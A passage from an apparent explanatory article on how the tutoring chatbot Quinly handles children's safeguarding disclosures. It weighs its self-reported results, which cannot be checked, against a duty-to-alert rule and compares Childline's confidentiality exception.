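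Quinly reports 3,289 conversations between July 2025 and January 2026, with no harmful content and appropriate signposting every time. It also says it keeps no conversation history, so it is unclear how anyone could check these results. It does not say how many children then spoke to an adult. Schools could find out by asking designated safeguarding leads (DSLs) to record when a student says the chatbot sent them.

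For a tutoring chatbot, the duty to alert is the better rule, as long as students know about it before they start typing. They came for help with schoolwork, and those who want a private conversation can still call Childline. Even Childline doesn't promise complete secrecy, and may contact someone else if it believes a child's life is in immediate danger. Quinly could adopt the same exception and keep nearly all its chats private, but it would need a way to identify the child.
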